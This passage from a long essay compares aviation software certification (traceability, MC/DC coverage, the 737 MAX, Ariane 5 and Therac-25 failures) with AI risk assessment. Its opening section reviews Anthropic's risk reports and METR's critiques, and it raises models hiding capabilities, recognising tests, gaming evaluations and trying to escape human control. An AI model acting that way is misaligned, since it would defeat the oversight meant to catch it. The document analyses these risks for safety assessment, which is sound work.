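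In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In May 2026, METR found that an argument in Anthropic's next report, on the risk of models automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

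Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is much longer. Its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Among them are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model does misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe.
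- The company has considered the right threats.

The claim about threats resembles the landing-gear team's claim that its requirements cover every situation, and is just as hard to establish. Anthropic also lists counter-arguments. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good test results less reassuring. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

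According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

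This shows the value of writing the argument down. METR could accept the conclusion, reject much of the support for it and identify the premise that mattered most. That premise is also the one most likely to stop being true, since a more capable model would undermine it even if nothing else changed.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Unlike an aviation regulator, METR can only publish its opinion and cannot demand more evidence or refuse approval.

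For a second review, in November, METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

Even with better access, outsiders would still lack agreed tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. Anthropic's numbered claims are structured, but outsiders have no standard way to check most of them. An assessor can test the landing-gear warning by setting the height to 400 feet, leaving the gear up and listening for the horn. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would try to escape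 human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on existing tests.

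## Does tracing code and measuring coverage prevent defects?

It is hard to check whether DO-178C makes aircraft software safe, just as it is hard for outsiders to check an AI company's claims about risk. Extending the standard's methods to AI is worthwhile only if they work for ordinary software. Supporters believe that traces help engineers change a program without breaking it, that tracing and coverage analysis find defects, and that a complete set of traces shows that somebody understands the system. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, mixed for the second and very thin for the third.

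### A good safety record with several possible causes

Graydon and Holloway call aviation's safety record with software excellent. Defenders of the standard cite this record more readily than any other argument, though it has exceptions, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Graydon and Holloway don't accept it as proof that DO-178C works. Careful companies may both follow the standard closely and write safe software, in which case their care could matter more than the standard. Several people at a workshop they organised in 2014 thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Similarly, most respondents to NASA's 1999 survey said they would have kept tracing without the rule.

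A fair test would compare certified software with similar uncertified software, but nearly all critical software on airliners has gone through some version of DO-178. Comparing versions of the standard is also difficult, because some assessors apply the same text more strictly than others.

The record also reflects what the software does. Terrain warning systems save lives, and they are too complex to build from simple hardware. Some of the credit belongs to the people who decided to install them, a decision unrelated to DO-178C. Graydon and Holloway add that a standard may have worked better for older systems than it will for new ones with more complex processors, more network connections or more autonomy.

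### What would show that a standard works?

Workshop participants disagreed about what it means for a standard to work. It might limit how uncertain anyone should be about the software's behaviour, prevent particular mistakes, or keep incompetent companies out of the business. Or it might simply give assessors the power to refuse approval until a company improves its design, in which case the exact wording of the objectives would matter much less.

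The most direct test is to count accidents or dangerous faults in software developed under different standards. Accidents are too rare for this, and companies are reluctant to release their fault records.

Researchers can instead test each technique separately, for example by planting faults in a program and counting how many reviewers find. Such experiments can show cause and effect. But a technique may be useful only in combination with another, as structural coverage is with requirements-based tests, so testing techniques separately may not show how well the whole standard works.

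A third approach is to check something that must be true if the standard works. For instance, level A software should have fewer dangerous faults than level B software. If it doesn't, the standard has a problem, though passing this check wouldn't rule out other failures of the standard.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators generally want each kind of catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The formula for testing reactor protection systems also works for flight hours if the failure rate is constant. With a target rate of *r* per hour, 99% confidence requires *t* hours without a failure:

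*t* = 4.6 ÷ *r* = 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years

Testing on a thousand computers running day and night would take 525 years. Lowering the confidence to 50% would still leave about 79 years. Any failure would mean fixing the program and starting again.

Experience in service isn't enough to show that a program meets the target either. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years and the program never fails. That makes 30 million hours, enough to show with 99% confidence that the program fails no more than about once in 6.5 million hours. The target is about 150 times stricter.

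Regulators therefore rely on reviews, traces and coverage instead, but by the same calculation, no one can confirm that these methods achieve the target. If level A software failed once every 100 million hours, ten years of flying would probably not reveal it.

### Traces help people change a program

In the best experiment on traces, *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects and provided traces for half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so that the results would depend on their understanding of the problem rather than their programming skill.

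With traces, people finished a task 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. An increase of that size would, for example, raise the number of tasks solved from four in ten to six in ten.

These effects are large, and the landing-gear example shows how they could arise. Without the trace table, an engineer raising the 500-foot limit would have to search the whole program for places that depend on that number, and might forget to change the test.

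The experiment did not involve certified aircraft software, and participants sketched changes on paper instead of implementing them. It also measured the benefit of traces but not the effort of creating and updating them. Still, the result agrees with the NASA survey, in which most respondents used traces to work out what a change might affect.

### Real traces are often incomplete

Traces help only if they are accurate, and in practice many are not. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, writes that companies rarely plan their traces and often add them as an afterthought. Mistakes in them go unnoticed, and the traces become less accurate as the software changes.

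Rempel describes an audit by Mäder and colleagues of traces that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when seeking approval for medical devices. The auditors compared the traces with FDA guidance. Every company had tried to follow the guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing and others were redundant. Some submissions lacked whole types of link, such as those from one kind of document to another.

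Some links were also at the wrong level of detail. If the landing-gear team linked S1 to the whole five-line program, every line would trace to a requirement, and the mute switch would no longer stand out as untraced.

The audit shows that requiring traces does not guarantee good ones, even when a regulator will see them. The auditors examined the documents and not the devices, so their findings do not establish that the devices were unsafe.

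Rempel and Mäder later studied 24 open-source projects and found that those with more complete traces tended to have lower defect rates. This is the most direct evidence that tracing prevents defects, but it has the same weakness as aviation's safety record, since a team that keeps good traces may be more careful in other ways. The projects were also not certified products, and their developers recorded links for their own use rather than for an assessor.

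### What MC/DC found in a satellite

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested about 6,000 lines of C that controlled where HETE-2, a small scientific satellite, pointed. They tested the software against its specification, measured which code those tests had missed, then wrote more tests until they reached MC/DC.

Much of the untested code handled errors, such as a failed sensor or an impossible reading. Most of it was correct, but the analysis and extra tests exposed several faults that the earlier tests had missed.

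One fault concerned the satellite's solar panels, which Dupuy and Leveson call paddles. Early in the project, the software stored 1 when they were open and 0 when they were folded. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so that the value with all four open became 15, but they did not update every line:

```
if (paddles_deployed == 1)
    use the figures for open paddles
else
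    use the figures for folded paddles
```

With the paddles open, the software compared 15 with 1 and used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. These were close enough to the correct figures that the satellite still behaved normally in simulation. The coverage report revealed the fault by showing that no test had made the condition true.

Another fault would have crashed the program when it tried to handle a bad reading from a magnetometer. A third was a poor design choice to ignore all the sun sensors when one reported an error. This was sensible for a brief interruption, but if a sensor had failed permanently, the satellite would have lost the use of the working ones too.

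The analysis also found code for features that the specification did not mention, including checks for time errors and for a faulty voltage reading. The DO-178 committee hoped structural coverage would reveal such code. A backward trace would also have found it if someone had made one.

There is much less evidence that aircraft software needs MC/DC rather than a weaker measure. Dupuy and Leveson report one problem that only MC/DC would have exposed, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage was enough to catch the fault in the paddle code, but they argue that this was luck, because decision coverage would have missed the fault if the programmers had written the condition slightly differently.

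Measuring coverage and writing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson did not try spending that time on something else, such as more tests of sensor failures, which might have found some of the same faults. They call their study a single data point and ask others to repeat it.

### How the layout of the code affects MC/DC

MC/DC took little more effort than decision coverage on HETE-2 because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, and the two measures are the same for decisions with a single condition. The programmers had written nested "if" statements instead of long conditions. Dupuy and Leveson warn that this style makes MC/DC easier to achieve but can also make the logic harder to follow. One of the faults they found came from confused branches of this kind.

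Programmers can also make MC/DC easier by splitting one decision into several. Suppose the horn should sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet or descending fast, and its gear is not down. Written as a single decision, this needs at least four tests for MC/DC. A programmer could instead write:

```
danger  = height_ft < 500 || fast_descent;
warning = danger && !gear_down;
```

The symbol `||` means "or". Three tests now achieve MC/DC on both lines:

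| Below 500 feet | Fast descent | Gear not down | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | sounds |
| false | true | false | silent |
| false | false | true | silent |

The only test with a fast descent has the gear down, so the horn would be silent whether or not the software noticed the descent. None of the tests shows that a fast descent can set off the horn. Both versions of the program behave the same way and reach 100% coverage, but the tests for the split version are weaker. A company that wants to save money on testing therefore has a reason to split its code.

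### Does more coverage mean better tests?

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied coverage on a much larger scale, using five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They used a tool to make almost 148,000 faulty versions, each with one small change such as a different constant or a missing instruction. They then drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' own tests and compared each set's coverage with the share of faults it caught.

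Test sets with higher coverage generally caught more faults, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the connection was weaker. On their scale, 1 means the set with higher coverage always catches more faults and 0 means coverage makes no difference. For a library that handles dates and times, the figure fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For one that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the comparison.

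Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the results no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that aviation's MC/DC requirement "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality".

That conclusion goes further than their data. They measured modified condition coverage, which is similar to MC/DC but not identical. Even the developers' full test suites reached only 9% to 70% on this measure, whereas level A software must reach full MC/DC or account for each gap. Some earlier researchers had found that coverage matters only when it is very high, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect.

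Inozemtseva and Holmes also drew their tests at random, while an aviation team writes a test for each requirement and then uses coverage to look for what it missed. They recommend coverage for finding parts of a program that need more testing. They oppose using a coverage figure as a target, which DO-178C tries to prevent by counting only requirements-based tests.

Holmes later studied the same question again with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), and they argued against comparing only test sets of equal size. A team that aims for full coverage keeps adding tests until it gets there, so the extra tests are part of the target's effect.

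Coverage analysis therefore finds some faults, as it did in the satellite, but high coverage is weak evidence that few faults remain. Neuron coverage, which adapts the idea to trained models, thus has an uncertain basis.

### Level A against level B: the C-130J

In the 1990s, before Britain took delivery of the C-130J Hercules military transport aircraft, the Ministry of Defence had outside specialists check its many safety-critical programs by static analysis, which examines code without running it (Granville and Harrison, 1998). The results seemed to offer a rare test of DO-178B because the specialists checked both level A and level B software, and MC/DC is one of the main differences between those levels.

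The published results included serious errors that the specialists had found in code already certified to level A. The two levels showed no statistically significant difference in the errors that remained. Programming language appeared to matter far more. Code in C had about ten times as many errors as code in Ada, which had about ten times as many as code in SPARK.

The comparison between levels, which critics of MC/DC still cite, may not mean much. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), an exchange on an email list for safety engineers, Roderick Chapman quotes an objection from Dewi Daniels, who had worked on the analysis at the inspection company Lloyd's Register. The project was short of time, so Daniels says the specialists examined the code before its developers had tested it. If so, the errors don't show whether DO-178B's tests would have caught them.

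Chapman asked whether this was true of all the code or only of the roughly half that Lloyd's Register had examined. Daniels (2019) replied that some of the software might have been through the full DO-178B process, but most had not.

Daniels had personally analysed the worst program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its design did not match its requirements, and its code did not match its design. DO-178B calls for reviews to catch these mismatches, so the program may be an example of software that had not yet been reviewed.

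Daniels was recalling work from about 1996, more than 20 years earlier, and had also helped write part of the aircraft's safety case. But Daniels led one of the teams, and the objection is specific enough that the C-130J should not count as evidence against MC/DC unless records show which programs had finished testing. The aircraft can't count as evidence for MC/DC either.

### Does a trace show that anyone understands the system?

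None of these studies tested whether the people who made the traces understood the software. Mäder and Egyed showed that traces can help someone understand software well enough to change it, but this doesn't prove that whoever made the traces understood it.

The FDA audit suggests that people can produce traces without much understanding. Some links were missing, and the auditors found it very difficult to work out the reason for individual links that were present. A reviewer who can't work out the reason for a link can confirm that it exists but can't judge whether it is right.

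A team can also understand its code perfectly and still have the wrong requirements. The drone engineers' trace table was complete, but their requirements had gaps. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements cause more trouble than faulty code. Traces would not reveal such faults unless a reviewer questioned the requirements.

Researchers could measure this by taking a trace table like the one for the landing gear, adding a false link from L2 to the mute switch, and counting how many reviewers object. Graydon and Holloway suggest similar experiments with planted faults, but warn that professionals are hard to recruit and that students may not perform like them. A realistic system would also take far longer to review than most volunteers could spare.

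The answer matters more when a language model makes the links. A programmer who writes "L2" beside a line of code has to choose that requirement, even if carelessly, but a model can fill in the whole table without an engineer thinking about any row. If the model's links are accurate, they should help the next person who has to change the program as much as links made by hand, but they would be no evidence that anyone had understood the program.

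## When requirements changed and the safety assessment did not

A trace table describes one version of a system. When a requirement changes, engineers can update the rows that mention it, but the safety assessment may depend on facts that no row records. Boeing analysed the hazards of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, then changed the function without revising the analysis. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people.

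### How a change should reach the safety assessment

Imagine that the maker of the landing-gear warning decides a horn is not enough. In the next version, the software will also lower the gear by itself if the aircraft is descending while the horn sounds. The team writes a new requirement and adds one line:

```
if (warning == ON && descending) extend_gear = ON;
```

A change impact analysis can start by following the links from the new requirement to the new line and its tests, but this step misses the danger. The new line depends on the warning, which depends on the stored height. L4, the derived requirement, keeps that height at its last valid value when the altimeter fails. If that happens at 400 feet just after take-off, the stored height stays at 400 feet for the whole flight. The old version would sound the horn needlessly, and the new one would also lower the gear as soon as the aircraft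 leaves its cruising height, at a speed that could damage it.

Nobody has changed L4, so the team will find this only by checking what the new line depends on as well as what it affects. The safety assessors then have to review L4 again, because they accepted it when a wrong height could only affect a horn. If they now class a wrong height as hazardous instead of major, the software moves from level C to level B, and even its unchanged lines need decision coverage and independent checks.

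The regulator may have to approve the change too. Under American rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics affecting airworthiness. Any other change is major and needs fuller approval. The company usually proposes the classification, so a poor impact analysis can also keep the regulator from examining a change.

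### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

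After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had added MCAS mainly for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly but in which the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules.

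The first version of the 737 MAX's MCAS software could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It activated only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, so a faulty angle reading alone would not have triggered it in level flight.

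Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly at low speed as it approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds and in ordinary 1g flight. MCAS could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the previous limit.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. An earlier MCAS, on an Air Force tanker, used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX version could act repeatedly. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

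### Which documents Boeing revised

The requirements for MCAS went through several lettered revisions. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The table combines findings from the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure:

| Item | Did Boeing revise it for low-speed MCAS? |
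|---|---|
| MCAS requirements | yes, in Revision D |
| Software | yes |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | no, it covered Revision C |
| System safety assessment | no, it stopped at Revision C |
| Certification plans for the FAA | no |
| Pilots' operating manual | Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft |

Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it concluded that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new safety assessment. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

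The analysis of sensor failures also stayed the same. Boeing had examined only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not make the rating worse. The analysis did not cover a single false reading on its own, which is much more likely than two failures at once and which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

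AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", a hazard rating too low to require more rigorous analysis of the failure. AirlineRatings reports that, because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement or repeated false activations in a simulator.

For more extreme manoeuvres, Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", a stricter rating with a limit of one failure in ten million. It multiplied the chance of MCAS failing by the chance of the aircraft flying in such conditions, which it took as one in 1,000. By that reasoning, MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000. The review team thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

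The certification rules had a similar gap. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a company that modifies an approved aircraft must assess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors fell into neither group because they worked as they had on the previous 737. MCAS depended on them, but the rule did not require companies to assess what a change depends on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and recommended extending it to "areas affecting a change".

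### What the FAA was told

Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider speed range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. This is compatible with the findings of the Transportation Department's inspector general. According to Courthouse News, the government's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the changes, including MCAS's much greater power to lower the nose.

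The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents the FAA did receive would not have revealed MCAS's inputs or the limits on its authority. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several files.

Some of this was deliberate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. About three hours after managers approved the redesign in 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether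 the pilot knew about it.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing, including 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. It at first kept the right to approve the two safety assessments related to MCAS, but gave Boeing that right in the last few months before certification. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's own certification organisation had about 1,500.

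Official bodies disagree about how much blame the certification process deserves. In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established procedures, but that weak FAA guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (AVweb, *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*). Republican leaders on the House committee also said, in a statement carried by AJOT, that the FAA's process was followed and that its assumptions should be re-examined. The Democratic staff were more critical, writing that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" if an aircraft that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months.

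### Four seconds to respond

The safety case for MCAS depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would recognise a false activation in one second and start to correct it three seconds later. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move by

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

and Boeing considered that easy to overcome. The same arithmetic shows how much the redesign mattered. At that rate, a command of 0.6 degrees ends after 2.2 seconds, before the pilot has done anything. A command of 2.5 degrees lasts 9.3 seconds. The first version was limited by its own design, whereas the second needed a quick pilot.

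The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second part of it appears in FAA guidance from 1968 and suits a test pilot who knows which failure is coming. Airline pilots in a NASA study took much longer to deal with abnormal events, even ones they expected.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to runaway movement of the stabiliser and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

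Boeing also assumed that repeated false activations would be no worse than a single one, because the pilots would correct each one before the next occurred. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS was working against attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. The reasons for accepting repeated activations were recorded in an email but not in the formal certification records.

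In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS and set off several alarms. Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of these together. MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019.

Boeing kept its requirements in a database but recorded assumptions like these in separate "coordination sheets". The review team found no visible link from the assumptions to the system's requirements, and no step that would make anyone recheck the assumptions after a change. A trace from the requirement "up to 2.5 degrees" to the assumption "the pilot responds within four seconds" would have given someone a reason to ask whether the assumption still justified the requirement.

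Even revising the safety assessment might not have been enough. An assessor who kept the four-second assumption would have calculated the same 1.08 degrees for the new version and could have approved it again. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible only if the FAA had questioned the four-second figure, which came from its own guidance.

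### Did MCAS meet its written requirements?

MCAS met its detailed requirements but not its broader ones. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the software pushed the nose down as specified. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's investigation agency, KNKT, criticised the design for relying on one sensor.

Boeing's requirements also stated that MCAS must not interact objectionably with the piloting of the aircraft or interfere with recovery from a dive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that it did both in the accidents. Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft told the committee that MCAS had put the aircraft into a dive that the crews could not recover from. Yet after the first crash, a draft FAA review of MCAS found no "noncompliances".

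These findings can all be true. MCAS would probably pass a test of dive recovery in which the sensor works and the pilot retrims immediately. Engineers can trace a dive recovery requirement to such a test and record a pass without noticing that the result depends on the pilot.

Another fault on the MAX was a mismatch between the design and the software. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft, because the software enabled it only with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing missed this in a test in 2015, found it in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. Although Boeing maintained that the alert was not necessary for safety, the FAA had approved a design that included it, and a working alert might have helped Lion Air find the faulty sensor before the fatal flight.

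### Ariane 5: the software stayed the same

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to navigation software reused from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it had to keep running for a while after lift-off, in case the countdown was interrupted late. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers left the function in because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

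The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which has a maximum value of 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in conversions of this kind, but they protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. This was reasonable for Ariane 4, because its trajectory kept the other three values small. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, which made the number too large for the 16-bit format.

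The computer then shut itself down, as its specification required after such an error. The backup computer ran the same program and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main flight computer interpreted the resulting diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

The software had not changed, but the trajectory had, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation system's requirements. Because the documents contained no speed limit, nobody could trace the unprotected conversion to one. A test with the real equipment and a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory could have exposed the fault, but the project did not run one before the launch.

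### Therac-25: the hardware that hid a fault

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer left most of that protection to software, some of which came from the older machines.

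In two accidents at a hospital in Texas, the operator entered X-ray mode by mistake and quickly corrected it to electron mode. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made in that time. One part of the program then prepared for X-rays while another prepared for electrons.

The Therac-20 turned out to have the same software fault. Users at one university had noticed that odd sequences of commands blew fuses, but the hardware stopped the beam, so the machine had not overdosed anyone. Years of safe use therefore showed that the whole machine was safe, but they showed little about the software on its own.

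The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing and use had reduced them. It gave no justification for its estimate of a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy.

In each case, the engineers had a record that connected part of the old system to its purpose or its dangers, but the record did not lead them to the check they needed:

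| | 737 MAX | Ariane 5 | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | MCAS gained low speeds and greater authority | the trajectory | software took over from hardware interlocks |
| What stayed the same | the sensors and the assumed pilot response | the navigation software | routines from older machines |
| Which link existed | from the first version of MCAS to a safety assessment | from the software to Ariane 4's needs | from overdoses to hardware failures |
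| Which check nobody triggered | a new safety assessment | a test with the new trajectory | an analysis of software faults |
| Why not | Boeing considered high speed the critical case | the requirements omitted the trajectory, and the software had worked before | the analysts assumed that testing and use had dealt with software errors |

Better tracing would have helped most with the 737 MAX, where the written requirements had changed and trace links could have led back to the safety assessment. It would have helped least with the Therac-25 because the analysts had decided in advance not to consider software errors.

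### Reforms after the 737 MAX

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2022) lists three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser. The corrected MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column.

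A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and to update that information as the design changes. It also bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The first rule addresses the out-of-date documents, and the second addresses the unexamined assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

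The inspector general made 14 further recommendations in 2021, and the FAA agreed to all of them, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, which took effect that September. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the agency to hurry, because the rule drew on an expert group's 2001 advice.

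The FAA has been slower to revise the Changed Product Rule. The 2020 act required the agency to make sure that companies evaluate changes at the level of the whole aircraft. Other countries apply a matching rule, so the FAA has to work with their regulators, and by mid-2025 it had not issued a final revision. Boeing also still does certification work on the FAA's behalf, under an authority the agency renewed for three years from June 2025.

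Two episodes suggest how hard it is to reform this process. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that, while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure. Those tests were supposed to replace an assumption about response time with evidence. In December 2022, Congress exempted two later versions of the MAX from a deadline it had set by law for modern crew alerts, though it required Boeing to add an independent check on the angle-of-attack readings.

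### Retraining as a change

All three accidents could have close counterparts in systems that use trained models, even without any change to the model. A company could let a network that suggests altitudes start to fly them, which would increase its authority as the redesign did for MCAS. It could sell a runway detector in a country whose runways look different, as Ariane 5 took old software onto a new trajectory. Or it could remove the old switch from the landing gear because the camera network had worked well beside it for years. As with the Therac-20, that record would mostly show that the two were safe together, since the switch might have been correcting the camera network's mistakes.

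An analysis that starts from a list of altered files would miss all three. The list would also have to include changes to the model's authority, its operating conditions, the systems that guard it, and how its users are assumed to respond.

When a programmer edits one line of ordinary code, engineers can often show that the edit cannot affect most of the program, and they retest only the rest. Retraining a neural network may change every weight, so they cannot set any part of it aside as unaffected. A better overall score can also hide new errors. Suppose a runway detector gets 100 of 10,000 test photographs wrong, and retraining corrects 60 of those errors but introduces 40 new ones. Its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.2%, but if all 40 new errors involve wet runways, the update has made landing in rain more dangerous.

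The company therefore has to repeat all the tests, compare the two versions photograph by photograph and examine each new error. It also has to check what else relied on the old version's behaviour. For instance, a guard that compares the network's output with a map may have limits that engineers chose to suit the old network's typical errors.

Ordinary change impact analysis still works on code that a language model rewrites, because reviewers can compare the two versions and follow the traces. The danger is the number of changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the Changed Product Rule handled single changes well but not their cumulative effect. If an AI rewrote a program every week during the five years that a large aircraft programme may take to certify, it would produce about 260 versions. Each might differ so little from the last that nobody reopened the safety assessment,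 even though the final version had little in common with the one originally assessed. One remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that was assessed, rather than with the previous week's.

Medical regulators have tried approving changes in advance. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, the maker of a device that uses AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can retrain its model within those limits without a new application. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan could not cover turning a program that advises doctors on a dose into one that delivers it.

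## Can review keep pace with code written by AI?

If an AI rewrites a certified program every week, somebody has to review every version. How much work this creates depends on which quantities grow:

| What grows | Why | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | a model may write fifty lines where a programmer would write five | read them |
| Requirements | the software gets new jobs, or the design involves more decisions | review each one and pass derived requirements to the safety assessment |
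| Trace links | there are more requirements or more pieces of code | judge whether the linked items match |
| Tests | there are more requirements, or more branches to cover | check the expected results |
| Changes | agents revise the program more often | analyse the impact of each change |

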